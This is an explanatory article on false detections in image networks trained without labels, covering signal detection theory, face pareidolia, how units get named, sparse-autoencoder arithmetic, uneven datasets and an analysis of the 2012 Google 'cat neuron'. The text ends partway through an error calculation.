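# False detections in image networks trained without labels: cat faces in clouds and random textures

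## What it means for a network to see a cat that is not there

An image network is a computer program that turns a picture into numbers. In a false detection, part of the network responds strongly to a picture that does not contain the object that part usually responds to. For example, a part that responds to photographs of cats may also respond to a cloud, a stain or a patch of bark. Parts that respond mostly to faces or animals can form even when engineers train the network without labels saying what each picture shows. The best-known case is the "cat neuron" that Google researchers reported in 2012. Deciding when such a response is a mistake involves statistics, the psychology of perception and a little philosophy, because the training includes no label "cat" and a person has to supply one.

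### Units and thresholds

An image network is made of units, or artificial neurons. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is a single number, the unit's activation. In the first layer of a network, the incoming numbers describe a small patch of pixels. In later layers they are the activations of earlier units, so a late unit can respond to an arrangement of edges and colours. Researchers call the pattern that raises a unit's activation the unit's feature. Many networks apply the same unit across the whole picture and so get an activation for each region.

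An activation becomes a detection only when someone picks a threshold and counts every activation above it as "present". Nothing inside the network determines where that threshold should be.

The weights come from training. In training with labels, a person has attached a word to each picture, and the program adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the word. Training without labels (also called unsupervised or self-supervised) replaces the word with a task whose score depends only on the pictures. In reconstruction, a common task of this kind, the network compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and redraws it from that list. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the two pictures, measured for instance as the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. This calculation includes neither the word "cat" nor any penalty for missing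 a cat.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Signal detection theory, a set of tools from psychology, can be used to score a detector. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recommend it for any task in which people must tell two types of stimuli apart, and the same arithmetic works for a unit in a network. The hit rate is the share of pictures containing the target on which the detector responds. The false-alarm rate is the share of pictures without the target on which it responds. In a memory-test example from WISE's teaching page *Signal Detection*, someone calls 40 of 50 old items old and also calls 5 of 50 new items old, which gives a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

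Those two rates do not settle how far to trust a response. That depends also on the base rate, which is how common the thing is among the pictures the detector meets. Bayes' rule joins them, and it is simplest in odds. Posterior odds, as DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby write on the forum LessWrong, equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For a cat detector this comes to:

odds of a cat, given a response = (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate) × odds of a cat beforehand

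A detector with the rates from the memory test has a likelihood ratio of 8. If half the pictures contain cats, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 8 to 1, so about 89% of the pictures it responds to contain a cat. If only one picture in a hundred contains a cat, the prior odds fall to 1 to 99 and the posterior odds to 8 to 99, so only about 7% of the pictures it responds to contain a cat, although the detector's rates have not changed.

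In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured single units in AlexNet, an influential image classifier trained with labels. They used 721,536 photographs, of which 1,241 showed monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed monarchs. By a rule from earlier research, a unit is a detector for a class if more than three-quarters of its top 60 photographs belong to that class, so this unit counts as a butterfly detector. But those 59 are under 5% of the monarchs, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When the threshold is set where the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate is widest (0.82 for this unit), over 99% of the photographs above it show something other than a monarch, by the paper's count.

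The paper calls that last figure a false-alarm rate, which it is not. With a gap of 0.82, the false-alarm rate proper can be at most 0.18. The base rate does the rest, since only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch. (For the unit with the widest gap, 0.91, the same arithmetic allows at most about 98% of wrong photographs, a little less than the paper reports.)

### False detection and its neighbours

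A false detection is a response above threshold to an input that lacks the thing the unit is thought to detect. Most of the difficulty is in establishing whether the unit really detects that thing. Three other things look much like a false detection and need to be distinguished from it.

Suppose that most of the cats in a training set lie on sofas. A unit may learn to respond to sofas, and anyone who tests it on that set will find that cats activate it. The link between sofas and cats is a spurious correlation, because the sofa accompanies the cat without being part of it. This correlation causes a false detection when an empty sofa activates the "cat" unit. If the sofa has a cat on it, the unit may be right for the wrong reason, but that is not a false detection. A cloud with a round outline and two points on top activates the unit because the cloud itself looks like a cat. It is not always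 possible to tell whether a unit is responding to a likeness or to something that accompanies the object. Gale and colleagues could conclude only that their butterfly unit responded to some unknown feature that is more common in monarch pictures than in others.

Added content is an error in a network's output. For example, an image generator may draw a cat's face into a lawn when neither the request nor any input picture included one, and anyone can see the face in the result. When a cat-face unit responds to a picture of a lawn, the picture doesn't change. The two errors may have overlapping causes, but a drawn face doesn't prove that a unit first detected one in the grass.

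Most of the vocabulary comes from a human experience called face pareidolia, which *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) describes as the perception of face-like structure in otherwise random stimuli, such as coffee stains and clouds. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) recorded brain activity while volunteers looked at 32 objects with an illusory face, 32 closely matched objects without one, and 32 human faces. About 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the response to illusory faces was more like the response to real faces than the response to matched objects was. By 260 milliseconds, it had shifted to resemble the response to ordinary objects. The impression of a face lasts much longer than that, so a person can see a face in a teapot while knowing that it is a teapot.

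Clinicians test whether people who see a face in noise also know that it isn't there. *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson's disease* describes the Noise Pareidolia Test, in which a patient looks at 40 images of black-and-white noise, eight of which have a real face hidden inside. If the patient says that something looks like a face, the examiner asks whether there is an actual face or only something that resembles one, and counts only the claim of an actual face as an error. A unit in a network can't be asked this follow-up question. It outputs a single number, which cannot represent both "looks like a cat" and "is not a cat", though other units in the same network might represent the second judgment.

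### A cloud, a cartoon, wood grain, noise

A cat-shaped cloud contains no cat, so a "cat" unit that responds to it has made a false detection if "cat" means the animal, but a correct one if it means the shape. Human reports have the same ambiguity. Hamilton and colleagues open their paper with the scene in which Hamlet gets Polonius to agree that one cloud resembles a camel, a weasel and a whale. Polonius may be right each time if he is only reporting a likeness.

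Few people would call a network's response to a cartoon cat an error, even though there is no more a real cat in the drawing than in a cloud. The difference is that someone drew the cartoon to be a cat, a fact about its history that its pixels may not show. Whether a response is an error also depends on what the network is used for. A cartoon cat is a correct result for a picture-search service but a false alarm for a camera that opens a cat flap.

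Wood grain contains no animal and nobody made it to depict one, so detecting a cat in it is an error. It is harder to tell whether the grain's resemblance to a cat caused the detection. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) reports a test of three vision-language models (programs that answer questions about pictures) on a patch of grain in which people see a smiling face. Asked what kind of face it was, all three answered "human". When the researchers cut the patch into tiles and shuffled them until no face was left, two of the three still answered "human", and one, Qwen2-VL, did so even after they flattened the patch to a single colour. These models learned from pictures paired with text, so they are poor substitutes for a network trained without labels, but the same control can be applied to such a network. If shuffled grain activates a "cat face" unit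 as strongly as the intact grain does, the resemblance to a cat did not cause the response.

Whoever generates an image of pure noise knows that nothing is there, so any detection in it counts as a false alarm. In *Seeing Jesus in toast* (2014), Liu, Li and colleagues showed volunteers only noise but led them to believe that half the images contained faces, and the volunteers reported a face 34% of the time. Even in noise, though, a response may follow an accidental likeness, because specks sometimes fall roughly where eyes and a mouth would be.

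A model can also report a person when nothing in the image resembles one. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL called every single-colour patch "human" when the question described the categories as kinds of face, but called none of them "human" when the question gave only the category names. When they asked it to describe such patches, it reported a person in all 20, and it described the same person when they gave it no image. *Face pareidolia* is the wrong term for these responses. *Face pareidolia in male schizophrenia*, a clinical paper, reserves pareidolia for cases where something in the visual input matches an internal template of a face, and holds that a hallucination needs no suitable input.

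### Who names the unit

In all these cases the verdict depended on a unit's name, which a network trained without labels does not provide. A researcher looks at what activates the unit and picks a word. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) makes this systematic and applies its method to networks trained with and without labels. The method starts with pictures in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each of many concepts appears. For each unit and concept, it divides the area where the unit's active region and the marked region overlap by the total area the two cover. A unit that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept, and if several concepts qualify, the unit gets the name of the highest-scoring one. A unit can therefore get a name with rather little overlap. The name also has to come from the list of marked concepts, so a unit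 tuned to two triangles above a disc could be named "cat" simply because the list includes cats but not that shape.

A high hit rate does not reveal that a unit's name is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests scoring methods by cutting a correct concept to half its extent, so that the unit responds to everything the name covers and to an equal amount outside it. The paper reports that a score based only on how reliably the named things activate the unit caught the fault in fewer than half of the trials with real units, and in none with idealised ones.

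Biologists have the same trouble interpreting neurons. Researchers call some neurons in the monkey brain face cells because they respond much more to faces than to other things, but these cells also respond to illusory faces, such as a teapot that looks like a face. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, a study of eight monkeys, found that this preference remained when the experimenters destroyed the face-like layout. People's ratings of how face-like a picture looked did not explain the cells' activity either. Perhaps the cells were responding to an object's parts without mistaking the object for a face, and the name "face cell" overstates what they detect.

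If both cats and cat-like clouds activate a unit, we could say that it detects cats and errs on clouds, or that it detects cats-or-cat-like-clouds and never errs. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The standard example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, is a frog that snaps at flies. The frog's eye may signal a fly or just a small black spot. If it signals a spot, the frog makes no error when it snaps at a pellet. Jerry Fodor proposed a solution called asymmetric dependency in 1987, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its history. On his account, a fox at dusk can trigger the thought "dog" only because dogs trigger it, but dogs would still trigger it even if foxes did not. This asymmetry makes the response to the fox a mistake. A rough analogue can be tested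 in networks. An engineer could train one network without cats and another without clouds, and see which responses disappear in each.

### Defect or price

Even after everyone agrees on the name, people read false detections in two ways. On one reading they are a defect: the unit responds to things it should ignore, and a better unit would not. On the other they are what a sensitive detector costs. Wardle and colleagues lean towards the second for human vision, and suggest that the brain has a fast, broadly tuned face detector which accepts extra false alarms in order to miss few faces. The arithmetic can favour such a bargain. Responding pays whenever the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds

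(cost of a false alarm × odds against a cat) ÷ cost of a miss

If the odds are 99 to 1 against the target being present, and a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, a detector should respond whenever the likelihood ratio is above 0.99. It should therefore respond even to evidence that favours neither side, which has a ratio of 1. In a news article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Hamilton offers a similar explanation for pareidolia, that it helped our ancestors spot a lurking tiger, but he also lists whether pareidolia is beneficial or detrimental as an open question.

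The view that these false detections are defects draws support from signal detection theory, which separates how well a detector tells two kinds of input apart from how readily it gives a positive response. The word "sensitivity" tends to blur the two. Kreichman, Brook and colleagues (2026) measured both in a memory task in *Have you really seen this illusory face before?* Pictures with illusory faces made people readier to say that they had seen a picture before, but did not consistently make them better at telling old pictures from new. Memory is several steps removed from a unit's response to a cloud, but the study shows that positive responses can increase without any gain in discrimination.

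The idea that false detections are accepted in order to miss fewer real cats is harder to apply to a network trained without labels. Natural selection could balance missed tigers against needless startles. But reconstruction training penalizes neither missed cats nor false detections, so it is not obvious who made this tradeoff, unless it was the person who later chose the threshold. We can still measure the tradeoff by raising the threshold until the unit no longer detects cats in clouds, then counting how many real cats it also stops detecting.

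## Why learning without labels favours frequent patterns

Training a network to reconstruct its input can include a penalty for activating units. The network behind the 2012 cat neuron was a sparse autoencoder, so it learned to reconstruct its input while keeping most of its units near zero. Such training tends to give common patterns their own units, and these units also respond to inputs that merely resemble their patterns. How often cats appear in the training pictures largely determines whether the network develops a cat unit. In the standard setup, more frequent cats do not make that unit respond more readily.

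### Reconstruction error plus a price on activity

An autoencoder receives an input x, which is a list of numbers. Each unit has an activation a and a direction d. The direction is a list as long as x, and it holds the pattern that the unit contributes to the reconstruction. The network multiplies each direction by its unit's activation and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, x̂. (Most versions also add a constant.) Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, give the standard objective for one input:

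loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, a sum of squared differences, and minimising it makes the network keep information about the input. The other term is the sparsity penalty. Activations in this version are never negative, so their sum measures how much activity the reconstruction uses, and λ sets how heavily that activity is penalised. If λ were zero, the network could use every unit a little for every picture, and no unit would need to represent anything in particular. A very large λ would make the total loss lowest when every unit is at zero. Muhamed and colleagues also fix the length of each direction at one. Otherwise, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, halving the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

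The network in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) used a variant that set λ to 0.1 and penalised the overall activity of groups of neighbouring filters. It had three such stages, trained together. The first took pixels as input, and each later stage took the previous stage's output. The algebra below uses the standard form with a single unit, so its numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not describe this network.

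### What one unit saves

Take a unit with direction d and an input x. The match between them is c = d·x: multiply each number in d by the corresponding number in x and add up the products. The best activation a for this input is the one that minimises

‖x − ad‖² + λ|a|

Because d has length one, the squared error expands to ‖x‖² − 2ac + a². For a positive activation, the whole loss can then be written as

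‖x‖² + (a − (c − λ/2))² − (c − λ/2)²

Only the middle part depends on a, and its minimum is zero, at a = c − λ/2. This is the best activation if c is greater than λ/2. For a weaker match, the best activation is zero, because any response would add more to the penalty than it removed from the rest of the loss. When the unit does respond, it lowers the loss by (c − λ/2)².

### Frequent patterns win units

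Training lowers the average loss over all inputs, and a network has a limited number of units. If a pattern appears in a share p of the inputs with strength s, a unit devoted to it is worth roughly

p × (s − λ/2)²

which is how often the pattern occurs times the error that the unit saves each time. Suppose that cat faces appear in 2% of the pictures with strength 1, that pangolin faces appear in one picture in 10,000 with strength 3, and that λ is 0.1. The cat unit is worth 0.02 × 0.95², or about 0.018. The pangolin unit saves almost ten times as much whenever a pangolin appears, but it is worth only 0.0001 × 2.95², or about 0.0009. If there is one unit to spare, giving it to cats lowers the average loss about twenty times as much. The pangolin faces would need a strength of about 13.5 to draw level.

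Training favours the cat pattern without comparing these two values, because it adjusts the weights after each small batch of pictures to reduce the error on that batch. Le and colleagues used batches of 100. At the frequencies in the example, a batch would typically contain two cats, while only about one batch in a hundred would contain a pangolin, so far more updates push the weights towards the cat pattern. The calculation assumes that the two patterns hardly overlap. If existing units can already reconstruct much of a pangolin's face, a pangolin unit is worth even less.

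A network can develop a unit that responds to a pattern even when that pattern is not very common in its training data. Le and colleagues ran an ordinary face detector over 100,000 patches sampled from their training pictures, and it marked fewer than 3% as faces. Their network still developed a unit that responded mostly to faces. When they removed every picture in which the detector found a face and trained again, the best unit's accuracy on faces fell by about nine percentage points.

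### A learned pattern is used on lookalikes

Now let the input x be a cloud, scaled to length one, and suppose that its match with the cat direction is 0.3. With λ at 0.1, the best activation is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.9375. The network therefore codes the cloud partly as a cat. The reduction of 0.0625 is small, but nothing in the formula offsets it.

A cat that matched the direction perfectly would get an activation of 0.95. The cloud would count as a false detection at a threshold of 0.2 but go unrecorded at 0.5. However, the match depends on contrast as well as shape. If the same cloud had four times the contrast, c would rise to 1.2 and the activation to 1.15, which is higher than the perfect cat's.

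A patch of 18 by 18 grey pixels is a list of 324 numbers. If the patch is random noise scaled to length one, its match with any given direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighteenth, or about 0.056. Roughly 18% of such patches would exceed 0.05 and activate the unit, nearly all of them very weakly. Fewer than one in ten million would reach a match of 0.3. Noise alone can therefore activate many units weakly, but a response as large as the cloud's requires some structure in common with the cat pattern, such as a rounded outline or two dark spots side by side.

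The cat unit's response also depends on which other units the network has. If one of them has the cloud's exact shape as its direction, the best solution is to give that unit an activation of 0.95 and the cat unit zero. This leaves one-twentieth of the cloud unexplained, and the remainder's match with the cat direction is only 0.015, too small to justify the penalty for activating the cat unit. The loss drops to 0.0975. Without such a unit, the cat unit responds because no other unit matches the cloud better. Cats are common enough to have a unit, but any one cloud shape is probably too rare to have one, so the network uses the cat unit to code the cloud.

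A trained autoencoder computes its activations in one pass instead of searching for the best ones for each picture. Its weights did well on average over the training pictures, so on an unfamiliar input the result can be higher or lower than the best value. The algebra shows what training rewards, but whether a given unit responds to a given cloud still has to be measured.

### Does frequency lower the threshold?

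A unit starts to respond when its match exceeds λ/2. With one λ for the whole network, this threshold is the same for the cat unit as for the unit that detects the rarest learned pattern. The formula therefore does not imply that a network trained on many cats will detect another more readily.

Frequency would lower the threshold if the penalty reflected a different prior expectation for each unit. The objective can be read as a calculation of the most probable activation. On that reading, the squared error corresponds to random noise with variance σ², and the penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a tail on each side. If m is the average size of the unit's activation under this distribution, then

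λ = 2σ² ÷ m

and the threshold is σ² ÷ m. A unit with a larger average activation gets a lower threshold. Say the cat unit's average is ten times that of a pangolin unit, so that λ is 0.1 for cats and 1 for pangolins. The thresholds are then 0.05 and 0.5. An input that matched both directions at 0.3 would activate the cat unit and leave the pangolin unit at zero. A single shared λ amounts to assuming beforehand that every pattern is equally common, whatever the training pictures contain.

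The encoder that Muhamed and colleagues describe adds a learned bias to each unit's sum, then sets negative results to zero, so the bias works as a threshold for that unit. With a single unit, the ideal bias is −λ/2 however often its pattern occurs. When many units overlap, though, the encoder cannot determine perfectly in one pass which of them should respond, and the best compromise depends on how often each pattern occurs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs that use other rules. One learns a threshold for each unit, and another, called TopK, keeps a set number of the highest activations, 32 in this study, and discards the rest. A picture that matches no direction well can therefore still leave 32 units active, because TopK keeps the highest activations even when all of them are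 weak.

### Contrast normalisation

With the standard formula, a faint pattern is less likely to cause a false detection. At a twentieth of its contrast, the cloud's match with the cat direction would be 0.015 and the unit would stay at zero. Local contrast normalisation, the last step in each of the three stages of the 2012 network, removes much of that protection.

The step has two parts. The subtractive part takes each value h and subtracts a weighted average of the values around it, with nearer neighbours counting for more. This leaves g, the amount by which the value stands out from its surroundings. The divisive part then divides g by the typical size of such differences nearby:

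y = g ÷ max(0.01, √(weighted average of g² nearby))

Around a strong edge, g might range from −1 to 1, so the divisor is about 1 and the edge is unchanged. In a pale cloud, g might range from −0.05 to 0.05, so the divisor is about 0.05 and the texture becomes twenty times as strong, on the same scale as the edge. The divisor's floor of 0.01 limits the magnification to a hundredfold. A nearly even patch of sky with differences of 0.002 would therefore come out at 0.2.

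A unit in the next stage receives y, so the pale cloud can regain its match of 0.3 and its activation of 0.25. Normalisation doesn't make the cloud more like a cat, but it stops low contrast from weakening the unit's response and high contrast from strengthening it. The glaring cloud that scored higher than the perfect cat in the earlier example would therefore also return to about 0.25.

Normalisation is usually meant to make a cat in dim light produce much the same response as a cat in sunshine. When Le and colleagues removed it and retrained the network, accuracy on faces, cats and human bodies fell by three to five points. Those accuracies combine hits and correct rejections on photographs, so they don't show whether normalisation also made the units respond more often to faint texture. Judging by the arithmetic, it should do so for textures that have some of the right shape.

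### Rare concepts in sparse autoencoders

Much of the evidence that frequency decides which patterns a network develops units for comes from sparse autoencoders trained on the internal activations of other networks, often language models. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how often each learned feature was active on 100,000 unseen pieces of text. The frequencies roughly followed a power law, with a few features active very often and many active rarely. Among the rarest features, the frequencies fell more steeply than a power law would predict.

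That pattern could simply reflect the text. Muhamed and colleagues tested whether changing the data changes the features. They took an autoencoder with 16,384 units, already trained on activations from the language model Gemma-2b, and continued training one version on general web text and another on passages from the same web text that a search system had selected for their similarity to physics papers. Both versions had the same objective, and only the frequencies in the data differed. The version trained on the physics-like passages had features for a markedly larger share of the rare words in physics papers.

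The same researchers also tried changing the objective. In place of the average loss they used a tilted loss,

(1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In the earlier example, a pangolin with no unit to describe it has a loss of 9 and such a cat has a loss of 1. With t at 1, pangolins contribute 0.0001 × e⁹, or 0.81, to the average inside the logarithm, and cats contribute 0.02 × e, or 0.054, so the next unit would now go to pangolins. Muhamed and colleagues report that the tilted loss covers more rare concepts, but less precisely, with features that are broader and less specialised. This is a drawback for false detections, because a broad feature responds to more things.

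There is less direct evidence from pictures. Klotz and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of two image networks and looked for units that matched concepts people had marked in photographs. Birds with purple underparts are very rare in the set, and the four pictures that most strongly activated the best-matching units showed no such bird. Klotz and colleagues attribute this failure to rarity. That is plausible, but it is a single example and they did not vary the number of purple birds. Another of their examples resembles the cloud problem. In an autoencoder with 256 units, the four top pictures for the unit that best matched "horse" were three horses and a dog.

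### Uneven picture collections

Product shots and documents dominate pictures gathered from the web, according to *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025), which describes a network trained to reconstruct pixels. The network's developers correct for this partly by measuring how hard each picture is to reconstruct and sampling the easy ones less often. They separately filter text-heavy pictures, which they identify by their narrow range of colours, because a page of print can be hard to reconstruct yet add little variety. Both steps change how common each kind of picture is before training starts, in effect overriding the balance of the raw collection.

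*DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a large network trained without labels, measured how much such corrections help. The team grouped about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts into clusters of similar pictures at five levels, then sampled evenly across the clusters to get 1.7 billion. They trained versions of the network on differently selected data and compared them on standard tasks. With the raw pictures, the network scored 70.1 on iNaturalist, a test of telling plant and animal species apart, and 63.3 on finding pictures of the same Paris landmark. With the evenly sampled pictures, it scored 81.3 and 85.2. Even sampling slightly lowered the score on one ImageNet test, which covers more familiar objects, from 80.1 to 79.4. The final mixture did better still, with 87.0 on iNaturalist, but it also included pictures chosen for their similarity to established datasets, a method *DINOv2*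 (2023) had used earlier, so not all of that gain can be attributed to balance.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, DINOv3 is trained mostly by comparing different views of a picture and predicting internal descriptions of hidden patches. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that several methods of this family favour features that divide the pictures into groups of roughly equal size. In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit pasted into its corner, and some digits were much more common than others. A network with the usual preference for equal groups discarded all the digits, including the common ones. A network whose preference was changed to match the uneven frequencies kept them. The result that training favours frequent patterns therefore concerns average reconstruction error, and does not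 carry over unchanged to every kind of training without labels.

Assran and colleagues also trained networks on batches that each contained only a few classes of object. Three methods that compare pictures within a batch lost between 11 and 18 points on ImageNet, while a method that reconstructs pixels lost 0.1. The experiment does not test whether reconstruction is immune to imbalance, because every picture kept the same overall chance of being selected. Only the other pictures in its batch changed, and a loss computed one picture at a time does not depend on those.

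Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (*Divide and Contrast*, 2021) found that contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell each picture from others, produces worse features on less curated collections. They suspect that the uneven mix of classes is the cause, because it leaves the network with fewer useful pictures to compare.

### Less harm than with labels

These results all compare label-free training on uneven data with label-free training on balanced data. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) also tested training with labels. They trained networks both ways on balanced and uneven versions of two picture collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, keeping the number of pictures equal. Uneven data reduced accuracy less in networks trained without labels, in every configuration they tried.

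The researchers proposed that a network trained with labels can ignore whatever it doesn't need to predict them. To test this, they built a dataset with five common classes of 5,000 pictures each and five rare classes of ten pictures each. In the common classes, the left half of each picture showed the labelled object and the right half came from a random picture. In the rare classes, the left half was blank and the object was on the right. The network trained with labels could classify the common pictures using only the left half, and it learned little from the right. The network trained without labels learned from both halves. The researchers then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their features, using 25,000 labelled pictures from the rare classes. The classifier reached 70.1% accuracy with features learned without labels and 44.3% with features learned with them. Features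 learned from the ten-picture classes alone gave 36.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

The two findings are compatible, because uneven data can harm label-free training and still harm labelled training more. But Liu and colleagues measured how well features support a later classifier, which is different from measuring false detections. Their explanation also gives some reason for caution. The label-free network did well on rare classes because it described them with features learned from common ones, and the cat unit does something similar when it responds to a cloud. This reuse helps when a later classifier can combine many features to identify what the picture shows, but it misleads a person who reads one unit alone and calls it a cat detector.

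### Would labels prevent the error?

Unlike reconstruction, training with labels raises the loss when the network answers "cat" for a picture labelled "cloud". But labelled training normally minimises an average as well. If cat-like clouds make up one training picture in 100,000, a mistake on them adds almost nothing to that average, and the network can score very well while still making it. AlexNet was trained with ordinary labels, and its butterfly unit still responded to pictures without a monarch. Labels would help most if someone collected many cat-like clouds and marked them as containing no cat.

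In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) compared eight label-free networks with 24 labelled ones and with human volunteers. As they added more random noise to photographs, the volunteers spread their wrong answers fairly evenly over the categories, whereas the networks whose answers they examined settled on a single category. A labelled network called nearly everything a knife, and three label-free networks chose "clock". Labelled and label-free networks also tended to fail on the same pictures, about as consistently as networks of the same kind did. When a picture combined one thing's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, most networks of both kinds went by the texture. A network that relies on texture, whether or not it was trained with labels, seems especially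 likely to mistake something furry-looking for fur.

The answers "knife" and "clock" need careful interpretation, because the test did not allow an answer such as "nothing". The label-free networks also needed a final classifier trained on labels to give any answers. The results therefore show that labels did not prevent a collapse into one false answer, but they do not show what individual units were doing beneath the classifier. One label-free method, SimCLR, was much more accurate than the others under moderate noise and came close to human accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether this came from its training objective or from the distortions, such as blur and shifted colours, that its developers applied to the training pictures.

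## The 2012 cat neuron and its false alarms

Before 2012, networks trained without labels had mostly developed units for simple things such as edges and blobs. Le and colleagues, from Google and Stanford, suspected that the networks and their training sets had been too small for anything more complicated. They trained a much larger network on stills from YouTube, then looked for and found units that responded to faces, human bodies and cats. The cat unit became famous, but its accuracy was modest, and the published figures leave its false-alarm rate very uncertain.

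### A unit for faces

The training set had one colour frame, 200 pixels square, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had nine layers in three stages. Each stage had one layer that filtered the input, one that pooled neighbouring results so that small shifts in position mattered less, and one that normalised contrast. The network had about a billion adjustable weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

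Training does not show what each unit detects, so the researchers tested every unit on 37,000 other pictures. These included 13,026 faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection and 23,974 distractors chosen at random from ImageNet. For each unit, the researchers found the lowest and highest activation, placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds between them, and calculated how many pictures the unit would sort correctly at each threshold. A unit's score was its accuracy at the best threshold, and the main result was the score of the best unit. The researchers chose both the threshold and the unit using the same pictures they used to calculate the score, which can inflate the result.

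The best unit sorted 81.7% of the pictures correctly. A program that always answered "no face" would score 64.8%, because that is the share of distractors in the test. The researchers also compared 100,000 random patches from the training pictures directly with the test pictures, using the similarity as if it were an activation. The best of these "linear filters" scored 74.0%, so part of the gain over 64.8% does not require a deep network.

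| Method | Faces | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, random weights | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 67.8% (67.2% in the text) |
| Best unit, trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| Best unit, full network | 81.7% | 74.6% (74.8% in the text) |
| Best unit, trained without face pictures | 72.5% | not reported |

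The last row shows the control experiment, in which the researchers retrained the network without face pictures. Its accuracy of 72.5% is slightly below that of the best linear filter, which is good evidence that much of the original unit's accuracy came from the faces in its training set.

In the control, even after the faces were removed, the best unit scored 7.7 percentage points higher than always answering "no", nearly half of the original margin of 16.9. A few faces probably escaped removal, but they seem unlikely to account for all of this. The unit may have responded to something that faces share with other things, such as a rounded outline or a plain background. Such a unit could score well above guessing on a face test without being tuned to faces, and it would likely respond to other objects with the same property.

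Removing contrast normalisation hurt the cat unit more than the face unit, and eliminated more than half of the cat unit's margin over always answering "no".

In another set of tests, the researchers moved, enlarged and rotated a small number of faces, and the face unit continued to respond. A unit that keeps responding when a face changes may also respond to an object that only resembles a face, such as a dinner plate, but the researchers did not run the matching test on such objects.

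### Looking for a cat unit

In a radio interview transcribed as WUOT's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats*, Andrew Ng, one of the researchers, explains that the team expected cats to be common on YouTube and so checked whether any unit detected them. They used 10,000 pictures of cat faces from an existing collection and 18,409 distractors from ImageNet, in the same proportions as the face test. The best unit scored 74.8% according to the paper's text and 74.6% according to one of its tables. Simpler ways of learning without labels did worse on the same task. Two other autoencoders scored 67.5% and 68.3%, and a method that sorts small pictures into clusters scored 68.5%.

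The name "cat neuron" is slightly too broad, because the test covered only cat faces. Jeff Dean, who helped lead the project, said in the *New York Times* story that made the unit famous that he thought the network probably had other units for side views of cats (Markoff, 2012, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*). If he was right, the cat neuron might not respond to a cat in profile.

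The cats and the distractors also came from different collections. Any consistent difference, such as how closely the photographer had framed the subject, could have helped a unit tell them apart. The test of human bodies avoided this problem because both kinds of picture came from one collection, and its best unit scored 76.7%. This result makes it less likely that differences between collections fully explain the units' scores, but it does not rule them out for cats.

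*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes a later repeat of the experiment on much cheaper hardware, using a similar network with 1.8 billion weights trained on 10 million YouTube thumbnails. The network's best units scored 88.2% on faces and 73.0% on cats, where guessing would give 64.7%. The best cat unit in a larger network, with about 11 billion weights, scored only 69.4%. The experiment therefore produced a cat unit again, but making the network larger did not make the unit more accurate. The paper suggests that networks of this size may need new algorithms or new methods of analysis.

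None of these scores is high enough to show that a single unit can serve as a cat detector. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) mention the 2012 cat unit as an example of a "grandmother cell", a unit that responds to one specific kind of thing. They argue that to qualify, a unit must respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. Even if the ten pictures that activate a unit most are all cats, it may respond weakly to other cats.

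They applied this standard to a network trained with labels, and found units that came close to meeting it for only a few kinds of object, including cats. Even for cats, they needed about 20 of the layer's 256 units to reach 90% of the whole layer's recognition performance. A single unit was useful, but the network spread much of what it had learned about cats over other units.

### About 7,160 errors

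The cat test used 28,409 pictures, so an accuracy of 74.8% means about 7,160 errors (or about 7,220 with the table's figure of 74.6%). A unit that never responded would make 10,000 errors, one for each cat picture, so the cat unit made about 28% fewer errors.

Le and colleagues plot the cat unit's activations for cats and for distractors, but they do not state how many errors were misses and how many were false alarms. The only firm constraint is

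10,000 × miss rate + 18,409 × false-alarm rate ≈ 7,160

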